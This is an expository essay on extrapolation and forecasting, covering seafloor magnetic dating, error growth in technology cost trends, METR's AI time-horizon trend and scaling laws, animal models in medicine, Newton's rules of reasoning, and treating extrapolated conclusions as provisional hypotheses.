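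P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x)).

The last term is the share of people in the new country who would hang up a net if they received one. Khosrowi says this information is missing before anyone hands out nets. The mathematics shows that we need this quantity, but we can't get its value from the mathematics alone.

Khosrowi raises a further problem with this kind of reweighting, which economists had also proposed. It assumes that a factor acts the same way in both populations. Extra lessons might help pupils in one region, but in another, pupils who take them might be mocked and lose confidence. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would then make the prediction worse. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the diagram would need an arrow from S to scores, and the simple formula would no longer apply. Leaving out that arrow is a claim about the world, and much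 of the justification for the extrapolation depends on that claim.

### Dating the ocean floor

Geologists have made at least one very long extrapolation that later measurements largely confirmed. Molten rock rises along mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and moves away on both sides. The field has reversed many times, so the ocean floor has magnetic stripes parallel to the ridges. By the 1960s geologists had used lava on land to date the reversals of roughly the last 4 million years. In 1968 James Heirtzler, Walter Pitman and three colleagues used these dates to estimate the ages of stripes going back about 80 million years.

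They did this by measuring how far the youngest dated stripes lay from the ridge. In the South Atlantic this gave a speed of about 19 km per million years on each side. If that speed had been constant, the age of any stripe would be its distance from the ridge divided by 19, so a stripe 1,500 km away would be about 79 million years old. The team had already observed the stripes at that distance, so it was extrapolating only their ages. The list of dated reversals would not have helped by itself, because reversals come at irregular intervals.

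In *Extrapolating Beyond the Last Data Point*, Kastens (2009) reports a conversation in which Pitman marvelled at how lucky the team had been. Kastens attributes the success to the model of seafloor spreading, which turned out to be correct. The model explained why the stripes existed and why they should be older farther from the ridge, but the team also had to assume that the speed was constant. The relative spacing of the stripes differs between oceans, so the speed can't have been constant in all of them. If the South Atlantic had spread at half its recent speed until 4 million years ago, the stripe at 1,500 km would be about 150 million years old. The team did have a few dated seafloor samples as a check.

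Within about a year, the drilling ship *Glomar Challenger* provided a much better check by taking cores across the South Atlantic. Fossils in the sediment just above the lava showed how old the sea floor was at each site, and the ages rose almost in proportion to distance from the ridge. About 1,000 km out, the fossils gave an age of 49 million years, compared with 53 million on the team's time scale. About 1,300 km out, they gave 67 million, compared with about 70 million. Later researchers used radioactive dating to fix more points along the sequence. They found that the speed of spreading had varied somewhat, and they revised some of the 1968 ages by roughly a tenth.

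## How quickly should confidence fall as a trend is extended?

Heirtzler's team had a model of how the stripes on the ocean floor formed, but an agent often has only a series of past values, such as a product's price each year, and no good account of what drives them. It can still learn how far such extrapolations tend to miss by making forecasts from the data available at earlier dates and comparing them with what happened.

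### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of technologies. Many costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the logarithm of the cost falls along a roughly straight line. If y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, their model is

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each year starts where the last one ended, so a shock moves all later values too. This model is called a random walk with drift.

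To forecast τ years ahead, the agent averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, and adds that estimate τ times to the latest value. The error has two sources:

- The τ future shocks are unpredictable. If they are independent, their variances add up to τσ².
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ².

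The total variance is therefore

σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With m = 10, the standard deviation of the error is about 1.05σ one year ahead, 4.5σ ten years ahead and 7.7σ twenty years ahead. If σ is 0.1, meaning yearly shocks of about 10%, a typical twenty-year forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.2.

While the horizon is short compared with the record, the first term dominates and the error grows roughly with the square root of τ. The two terms are equal when τ = m. Far beyond that, the error grows almost in proportion to τ. The error grows much more slowly for a straight line with independent noise around it. For the line through 11 observations in the earlier example, the standard deviation grows by only half between one and ten steps past the data, while for the random walk it grows more than fourfold.

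### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible past date, they estimated the drift using only the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated σ so that they could pool the results.

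The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but were about twice as large as it predicts for independent shocks, probably because an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. The table shows how much this carry-over changes the errors for a record of ten yearly changes, in multiples of the standard deviation of a yearly change.

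| Years ahead | Drift known exactly | Drift estimated, independent shocks | Drift estimated, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 10.4 |

The value of 0.63 was chosen because it matched the errors. Estimates from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25, so the higher figure may be compensating for something else, such as trends that changed speed. It is still the better choice for an agent that wants realistic error bars.

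The test's weakness is that it included only technologies whose costs fell over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. It excluded nuclear power, for example, whose costs rose. The results are therefore better evidence about how far falling costs stray from their trend than about whether a cost will keep falling. Even in this favourable group, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

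Farmer and Lafond forecast solar panel prices using 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when a panel cost $0.82 per watt. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 15%. Extending the trend to 2030 gives a middle forecast of about $0.15, but the 95% interval runs from about $0.02 to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Damped trends

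The solar forecast widens with time, but its middle still follows the old trend. An agent can also flatten the trend itself by making each step of the forecast smaller than the one before. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added this to a common method for forecasting sales. The method keeps running estimates of the current level S and the current change per period T, and gives recent observations more weight. Its forecast τ periods ahead is

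ŷ(τ) = S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ) × T.

The forecast is a straight line if the damping parameter φ is 1 and flat if φ is 0. For values in between, it levels off at S + Tφ/(1 − φ). With S = 100, T = 10 and φ = 0.9, it reaches 159 after ten periods and 179 after twenty, and never passes 190. The straight line reaches 200 after ten periods and 300 after twenty. The agent picks the φ that would have given the smallest one-step errors in the past.

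Gardner and McKenzie tested both versions on the 1,001 business, economic and population series of the first M competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had organised to compare forecasting methods. The table shows the errors as percentages of the true value.

| Periods ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, straight | Median error, damped | Median error, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
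| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13.0 |

Only monthly series have forecasts more than eight periods ahead, so the errors don't rise steadily. Damping helps most at long horizons, and it reduces the mean error more than the median, so much of the benefit comes from avoiding large overshoots. The gain is modest, though. Better starting values alone had cut the straight-line method's mean error at 18 months from 48.3% to 24.8%.

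The benefit also depended on the kind of data. In a sample of 111 series, the method damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly trends, which were erratic, and the forecasts improved. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, and the method damped only about a fifth of them. For these series, the two versions were about equally accurate. A rival system that damped every trend typically had small errors but had some extremely large ones. McKenzie and Gardner (2010) write that their method later did well in many other studies, and that a 2006 review of forecasting research recommended it.

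An agent that doesn't know what causes a trend therefore has some support for extending it if it has been steady for years. The agent should flatten the trend if recent changes have been erratic, and widen its error bars at least as fast as the formula requires. In Farmer and Lafond's test, error bars with θ = 0.63 stayed realistic even 20 years ahead, four times the length of the record behind each forecast, but they were very wide at that distance. They also depend on the assumption that future shocks will be of the same kind as past ones. Some industries set a written limit on how far anyone may extrapolate.

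### AI time horizons

Many people have extended the trend in AI time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve for how the models' success rate falls as tasks get longer. In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models, and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR (2026) gives the doubling time as 196 days.

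That trend implied 3.1 doublings over the next 20 months, from 50 minutes to about 7 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Reaching 27 hours from 50 minutes takes five doublings, or one every four months.

The forecast was too low by a factor of almost four, but a careful agent should have expected errors of that size. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. The size of the shocks, σ, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in natural logarithms. Doubling every 196 days is a rate of 1.29 a year, which gives a σ of about 1.0. With six years of history and a horizon of 1.67 years, the standard deviation of the forecast error is √(1.67 + 1.67²/6), or about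 1.46. That is a factor of 4.3 either way, so the one-standard-deviation range is 1.7 to 31 hours. This calculation is itself an extrapolation, because the fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing, improved at only 0.84 a year.

The 2025 paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, that suggestion was based on six data points. An agent that trusted those six points over the full record would have come closer to the result. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite for technology costs, where using more history improved forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. A long record reduces random error in the estimated drift, but it also keeps that estimate low after a trend has sped up.

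Part of the change may come from the measurement, since METR also changed the tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so they were of little use for measuring models with longer horizons. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but these soon became too easy as well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The November update added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The 50 minutes and the 27 hours therefore come from different tests. METR got the same 196 days when it combined the new January estimates with old ones for early models, so that change at least did not affect the long-run trend.

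Each doubling of the time a task takes people need not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficulty for AI rises with human time, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made some earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the speed of progress since March 2025, when the horizon was already past 30 minutes.

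The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

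### From benchmarks to real work

Using a time horizon to predict what AI can do in an ordinary job also means extrapolating from one kind of task to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed the research tasks staff gave them. The success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, then, the agents' 50% time horizon on these tasks was perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

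Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. At the same success rate, projections based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Real tasks are also messier than ones a computer can grade.

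Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's figures only partly support this. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete with 23% success therefore at least doubled in seven months. If success keeps dropping by 11 points each time task length doubles, that length roughly quadrupled, which is close to METR's pace. The benchmark may be a better guide to how fast agents are improving than to what they can do now. However, Naam finds slower growth at 80% success, and that threshold matters more for work that nobody checks.

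Tasks that need judgment are even further from the original data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, which makes the fields easy to train on, so Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

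How long the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it partly to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Another possible cause is that AI now speeds up AI research, which could keep the pace high. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic found that its models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,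 so outsiders can't fully check this conclusion.

Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 270 hours a year later, while a return to a doubling time of 196 days gives about 100. The gap comes entirely from the choice of trend, so it is a case of model dependence.

### Scaling laws

Developers of AI models also extrapolate over computing power. Before an expensive training run, they train several small models and fit a scaling law, a curve that relates performance to the amount of computation. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the forecast for a run with computation C as

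L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation can remove, and A and α describe how fast the loss approaches it. The logarithm of the loss above the floor follows a straight line against the logarithm of C. Distance from the data therefore depends on ratios, and going from 10 to 100 times the largest small run adds as much distance as going from 1 to 10 times. Uncertainty about α widens the forecast with this distance, and having to estimate the floor adds more. A change in the training data or method can also alter the curve itself.

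*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) examines how a mistake in one small run affects the forecast. Suppose a developer trains five models, each with four times the computation of the last, and fits a curve without a floor. If the measured loss of the largest model is 1% too high, the forecast is 1% too high at 16 times that model's computation and 1.4% too high at 256 times. The same mistake in the smallest model makes these forecasts 0.6% and 1% too low, respectively. It is most important to measure the runs at the ends of the range accurately because they have the most influence on the forecast.

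Users care more about a model's performance on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or solving problems, than about its loss, but forecasts of that performance are less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On others, performance got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, or stayed low and then jumped. The results also depended on details of the experiment. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's.

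*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found more encouraging results. Curves fitted directly to benchmark accuracy predicted the accuracy of larger models with an average error below 3 percentage points. But the largest of these models used only 6.7 times as much computation as the largest model in the fit, while computation varied by a factor of 2,000 among the fitted models. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast extended past the data by about a quarter of the range the data covered. The fit also excluded models that scored less than 5 points above random guessing.

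Accuracy is hardest to forecast from those excluded models, because the results of a small model that is guessing don't show how large a model must be to stop guessing. Their loss can still be informative. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that a model's loss on a test follows a smooth curve against its training loss even when its accuracy never gets high. The curve depends mainly on the training data, so a developer who changes the data needs new small runs before extending the curve.

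## Should extrapolated conclusions be held as provisional hypotheses?

A developer can check a forecast from a scaling curve by training the larger model, but has to decide whether to pay for that model before knowing the result. Until the model is trained, the forecast is better supported than a guess, but nobody has tested it at that size. The developer could treat it as a provisional hypothesis, a conclusion that an agent uses in reasoning or action but marks for testing and is ready to withdraw. Some philosophers of medicine think this gives extrapolations too much credit, while Isaac Newton gave them considerably more. A Bayesian, who expresses every degree of confidence as a probability, may see no need for the label.

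### Animals as a source of hypotheses

In the 1990s the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued that experiments on animals can suggest hypotheses about people but usually can't test them. The general view that extrapolation only suggests what to test is now called the hypothesis-generator account.

One example is phenol, a poison that mammals excrete after attaching it to another chemical. Pigs attach about 95% of it to glucuronic acid, but people attach only 12% to glucuronic acid and 80% to sulphate, so a prediction for people based on pigs would be badly wrong. A prediction based on rats would be closer, since they attach 45% to sulphate. Both predictions were reasonable beforehand, and only measurements on people could show which was closer.

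LaFollette and Shanks say that researchers can use an animal to test a claim about people only if the animal doesn't differ from people in any way that affects the result. Sharing most of a mechanism isn't enough, because the shared parts may depend on the parts that differ. Researchers can rule out such differences only by studying people, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

LaFollette and Shanks argue that the record of animal experiments has to include harmless substances as well as harmful ones. All of the roughly 30 known human carcinogens also cause cancer in rats at high doses, and a defender of animal experiments could cite this without appealing to mechanisms. But in one comparison, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that are probably harmless to people. If those figures are typical, a positive result in rats would raise a 10% probability that a substance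 causes cancer in people to only about 10.5%.

This is a strong argument against relying on that particular test, but it doesn't show that extrapolation never provides evidence. Tests on rats and mice give the same result for about 70% of the substances that researchers have tested on both. If rat tests were right about people equally often, for harmful and harmless substances alike, a positive result would raise the 10% probability to about 21%, which is weak evidence but more than a suggestion.

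LaFollette and Shanks doubt that an agent could rely on such a figure for a new substance. For example, if most known human carcinogens were closely related chemicals, the record would show only how rats respond to that family.

### Evidence that still needs testing

Baetu (2016), in *The 'Big Picture'*, examined how biologists use results from stand-ins for people, such as animals and cell cultures. A textbook account of a disease usually combines findings from many experimental setups, so it depends on many extrapolations. Researchers often made these before they knew enough about the mechanism to compare it across species. Baetu concludes that once researchers have checked a stand-in, they treat its results as evidence about people, but not as sufficient evidence. The conclusions are partly justified hypotheses that researchers continue to test.

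Research on how aflatoxin causes liver cancer shows why extrapolated conclusions should guide research but still be tested. Studies of animals and people suggested that aflatoxin and hepatitis B reinforce each other and that the damage develops in stages. This pointed to preventing the cancer by vaccinating people against hepatitis B, which health authorities now do in populations at risk, or by giving people drugs that act on the early stages. Such drugs worked in animals but gave no significant protection in clinical trials. The account gave researchers a reason to choose these two approaches over others, but they might have skipped the trials if they had treated it as established.

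In a later paper, Baetu argues that some extrapolations avoid the circle. One argument combines Pearl and Bareinboim's proofs about transportability with earlier research showing how the two populations differ.

The other argument is that testing a hypothesis in both people and a stand-in, such as an animal, also helps show whether the two are comparable. AIDS researchers, for example, ran tests in cell cultures, animals and people to check an explanation of how patients lose T cells, a type of immune cell. Once the results agreed, the researchers had a reason to treat these systems as comparable in further studies of the same mechanism.

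Baetu accepts that before any such check, an agent can only use the stand-in to generate hypotheses and test each one separately. The disagreement with LaFollette and Shanks is therefore mainly about how much a successful check on one question justifies trusting the stand-in on the next. The failed drugs show that it may justify less trust than researchers hope. Some of the disagreement also comes from mixing up purposes. Germain and Baetu point out in *Extrapolation in Biomedical Research* that people often lump together extrapolations with different aims, which makes them hard to assess. For instance, an animal study might be good enough for choosing which of a hundred chemicals to investigate first, but not for setting a safe dose.

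### Newton's rules

Newton's theory of gravity required a much bolder extrapolation than any of these. Pendulum experiments had shown that gold, wood, wheat and other materials near the Earth all have weight in proportion to their mass. Astronomers had observed moons circling planets and planets circling the Sun. Newton concluded that every body in the universe attracts every other.

Newton defended this step with rules of reasoning in *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*. Under Rule III, if a quality can't be made stronger or weaker and belongs to every body we can experiment on, we should treat it as belonging to all bodies, including those beyond the reach of experiment. Under Rule IV, added in the third edition of 1726, we should regard propositions reached by induction from phenomena as "accurately or very nearly true" until other phenomena make them more accurate or reveal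 exceptions. Merely imagined rival hypotheses don't count against them.

Walsh (2017), in *Newton: From Certainty to Probability?*, argues that Rule IV is not about probability. When an exception turns up, Newton advises making the proposition more accurate or narrowing its scope, while staying just as confident of what remains. For example, the law that the density of air rises in proportion to pressure fails at 500 atmospheres, which is a reason to stop using it there but not to doubt it at 50. But an agent that follows this advice stays confident about 500 atmospheres until someone finds the exception, and by then it may have made a serious mistake. Walsh noted in an earlier post that Newton doesn't claim such propositions are true, only that we should act as though they are.

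Newton held that if the Sun attracts Jupiter, then Jupiter attracts the Sun just as strongly, because every action has an equal reaction. But the evidence for that law came from bodies in contact. Biener recounts in *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi* that Newton's editor, Roger Cotes, objected by asking him to imagine an invisible hand pushing each planet towards the Sun. The reaction would then act on the hand, and the planet would not have to attract the Sun.

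Newton replied, in effect, that no phenomenon suggested such a hand. This doesn't show that there isn't one, but ignoring objections that no phenomenon suggests is a sensible policy. People can invent a similar objection to any extrapolation, so an agent that gave weight to all of them could never conclude anything beyond its data.

The policy is less helpful when an agent can't tell which conclusion came from induction and which is the imagined rival. For example, Rule IV doesn't determine whether to keep "all emeralds are green" or "all emeralds are grue".

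Rule III can also lead to false conclusions. Newton used it to infer that the smallest particles of matter are hard, because the bodies we handle are. But a solid is hard because of how its atoms hold together, and a single atom isn't hard in that sense. The same rule supported both this mistake and universal gravitation, so an extrapolation isn't much more likely to be true because it follows the rule.

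### Taking a law as exact

In *Closing the Loop*, Smith gives a better reason for Rule IV. When Newton started work, he knew of seven methods for calculating a planet's position, all accurate to about five minutes of arc, a sixth of the Moon's width. He also realised that the planets pull on one another and on the Sun, so no planet follows exactly the same path twice. Because the true motions were too complicated to calculate, several theories would always fit the observations about equally well. On Smith's reading, Newton responded by treating the law of gravity as exact and studying the discrepancies. If the law is exact, any lasting gap between calculation and observation must come from something the calculation left out.

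The best-known example is Uranus, which orbits about twice as far from the Sun as Saturn, the most distant planet Newton knew. By the mid-1840s it was about two minutes of arc away from its calculated position, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. An agent that regarded Newton's law of gravitation as only a good fit to the nearer planets might have decided that it was slightly less accurate at that distance. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams instead assumed that the law was exact, and each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the position Le Verrier had given.

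An agent that takes this approach may protect a false theory by inventing a missing factor for every discrepancy. Smith says that the factor must therefore have other checkable effects. Neptune, for example, is visible through a telescope and also disturbs the orbit of Saturn.

Newton seems to have followed this requirement. His calculation gave only half the rate at which the long axis of the Moon's orbit turns. He apparently suspected the Earth's magnetism, but he didn't assume it had exactly the strength needed to explain the difference. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut later tried changing the law of gravity, then found that a more complete calculation with the original law gave the right answer.

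Newton's law eventually failed this kind of test. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the theory predicted, and suggested that unseen matter near the Sun was responsible. Astronomers spent decades looking for this matter without success, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Smith points out that what astronomers had learned by relying on Newton's law, such as Neptune's effect on Uranus, still held after the change of theory.

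Agents can use this method only when they extrapolate from a theory that specifies the conditions under which its predictions would be exactly right. For example, a planet's orbit would be a perfect ellipse if only the Sun pulled on it. A curve fitted to data comes with no such conditions. If AI time horizons depart from an exponential trend, the reason may be that an exponential was the wrong curve, so the departure isn't necessarily evidence of a missing cause.

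Biener also doubts that Newton intended all this. Newton first set out the idea behind Rule IV in his reply to Cotes, where the issue was ordinary generalisation from known cases. The method has worked well in astronomy whether or not Newton meant the rule that way.

### Two agents who both say 0.8

A Bayesian can accept all of this and still object to the label "provisional". According to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that scientists should assign probabilities to theories without favouring any of them, and let other people use those probabilities for their own decisions. If an agent gives a conclusion a probability of 0.8, also calling the conclusion provisional seems to add only vagueness.

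To test this, suppose a seed company asks two advisers how likely a new wheat is to outperform the old one on a farm in a dry region. Ana has results from 98 farms in that region, and the new wheat did better on 79 of them. If she had no view beforehand about the success rate, the standard rule gives a probability of (79 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.8 for the next farm.

Ben has results only from wet regions, where the new wheat nearly always does better. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it also copes with drought. If it does, he expects it to succeed on 95% of dry farms, and if it doesn't, on only 20%. His probability that it will succeed on the next dry farm is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.8. The table shows how one trial on a dry farm would change each adviser's probability for the farm after that.

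| Adviser | Before the trial | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 98 dry farms | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Ben, wet farms only | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.91 |

Ana's probability is much more resilient than Ben's, meaning new evidence would change it less. *Credal resilience* notes that new information is usually worth more to an agent whose probabilities are less resilient, because it is more likely to change them. If selling the wheat is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 0.6, one failed trial would change Ben's advice but not Ana's.

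A single number therefore doesn't express all the caution an agent needs. A careful Bayesian can correctly reply that Ben has more than a single number. His full model includes the 80% chance that the wheat copes with drought and the success rates in either case, and the low resilience follows from these. That is a good reason for agents to report more than one figure, because people who hear only "0.8" can't work out how Ben arrived at it.

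The full model still covers only the possibilities Ben has thought of. The dry region might have a fungus that doesn't exist in the wet ones, and then neither of his two success rates would be right. Estimates of resilience have the same weakness. If Ana applied her 98 results to another country, the formula would give the same steady 0.8, although the farms there might be different.

The Venezuelan rainfall estimates that averaged only over versions of the Gumbel model had the same problem. Calling a conclusion provisional can remind readers that its probability depends on a model nobody has tested at the new point.

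### Acting on a conclusion without believing it

A company that asks Ben for advice may want to plan as if the wheat copes with drought, even if nobody there is convinced it does. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen allowed for this in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* by distinguishing belief from acceptance. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, which comes in degrees and can't be chosen. Acceptance is a policy that people adopt deliberately. It means including a proposition among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context, according to Cohen's definition as quoted in *Mind and Supermind*. A juror who feels sure that a defendant is guilty can still accept innocence as the premise for a verdict because the evidence in court fell short.

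Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can also make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. The seed company might accept that the wheat copes with drought when choosing sites for a trial, but not when deciding whether to advise farmers to replace their whole crop.

Accepting several propositions can be riskier than it looks, because the agent must also accept whatever it can see follows from them. If a plan depends on ten independent conclusions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. This is a serious problem for the composite accounts of disease that Baetu describes, because a treatment may depend on many extrapolated steps.

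Researchers sometimes commit to ideas they consider unlikely. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher imagines an entomologist named Ellie who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. Ellie considers this more likely than a new theory that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, but she works on the new theory because few others do. She defends it, plans her research around it and doesn't drop it at the first contrary result. Outside her work, she admits she doesn't believe it.

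Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. It is reasonable if the researcher doesn't know that the theory is false and aims to help the field, which learns more when someone develops each promising idea properly. Contrary evidence can be misleading, so a field benefits from people who don't give up on a theory too easily.

But this persistence conflicts with holding a hypothesis provisionally, which requires being ready to withdraw it. A research field can tolerate the persistence because other researchers are looking for faults. A company that endorses its own forecast may have no such critics. Fleisher also distinguishes endorsement from the attitude of an engineer who uses Newton's mechanics to build a bridge. The engineer knows that the theory isn't exactly true and relies on it because it is accurate enough.

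*'Holding' And 'Endorsing' Claims In The Course Of Scientific Activities* (2015) further divides the attitudes into holding, adopting and endorsing a claim at different moments of research, and argues that none of them is the same as Cohen's acceptance. Cohen's acceptance is the closest match for an agent that has to act on an extrapolation, as long as the agent also plans how to test the conclusion.

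### If every induction is provisional

Any generalisation might turn out to be wrong, and Rule IV applies to all of them. A sceptic could therefore say that calling extrapolations provisional doesn't distinguish them from anything else we have learned from experience.

The sceptic is right that all such conclusions are fallible, but not all of them are worth testing. Ana's conclusion could be wrong, though the company would learn very little from one more trial. Ben's depends on one untested assumption, which a cheap trial could check. The label "provisional hypothesis" is worth using in cases like Ben's, where plausible models give different predictions at the new point and a feasible test could change what the agent does.

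By this standard, some extrapolations don't need to be labeled provisional, such as Mill's expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow, while some interpolations do, such as a prediction in the middle of a wide gap in the data. An agent that labeled every conclusion provisional would soon stop paying attention to the label.

Calling a conclusion provisional should mean deciding what may depend on it while it is untested. The seed company can use Ben's conclusion to choose trial sites and buy seed for them. If it also bases sales forecasts or plans for a new warehouse on that conclusion, it should record that these depend on Ben's assumption, so it knows what to revise if the trial fails.

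Building on a conclusion can also test it. Smith describes how astronomers added each newly discovered influence to their calculations, which revealed smaller discrepancies and made it harder to explain them by inventing a convenient cause. This works only if errors become visible. If the company sold the wheat to farmers who never reported their yields, it would be relying on the conclusion without learning whether it was true.

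The agent should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the conclusion. Suppose the company plants the new wheat on ten dry farms and decides to drop Ben's conclusion if the wheat does better on six or fewer. If Ben's two success rates are right and the farms are independent, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a thousand, whether or not the wheat copes with drought. But all ten farms share the same weather. In an unusually wet year the wheat could pass without facing a drought, so the company should also specify how dry the season has to be for the trial to count.

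If the wheat fails, someone will probably suggest an excuse, such as a bad batch of seed. The requirement Smith describes is useful here too, because a bad batch should also have done poorly on wet farms, which the company can check. If the excuse doesn't hold up, Newton's advice about scope, as Walsh interprets it, is reasonable. The company should stop recommending the wheat for dry regions but need not lose confidence in it for wet ones.

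The agent should test a conclusion before many other decisions depend on it, and should usually start with the least resilient conclusions. A test on wheat may take one growing season. Other conclusions can't be tested directly. Researchers can't deliberately expose people to aflatoxin, for example, so they have to rely on animal experiments and observations of people exposed by accident. Such a conclusion may remain provisional for decades, and the agent should review it whenever relevant evidence appears.

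While a conclusion is untested, an agent should be most careful about acts that it can't undo. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Researchers later found that rats and mice are resistant to this effect. A reassuring result in those animals might have justified further tests in other species, but it would not have justified giving the drug to pregnant women. The trials of drugs against aflatoxin damage were a more suitable use of a provisional conclusion, because researchers could monitor the volunteers and stop if something went wrong. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance when farmers in a drought have no other crop to plant.

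### Where the positions still disagree

The main remaining dispute is over the default. Under Newton's rules, an agent relies on an extrapolation until phenomena contradict it, while LaFollette and Shanks would give it no weight as evidence until someone has tested it on the new subject. Both defaults make some sense in the fields they came from. Gravity acts the same way on every kind of body physicists have tested, but evolution often produces different mechanisms for the same task. Birds and mammals both oxygenate their blood, for example, but air flows through a bird's lungs in one direction and in and out of a mammal's. LaFollette and Shanks do allow that species differences probably don't matter for something as simple as the immediate effect of concentrated sulphuric acid on flesh.

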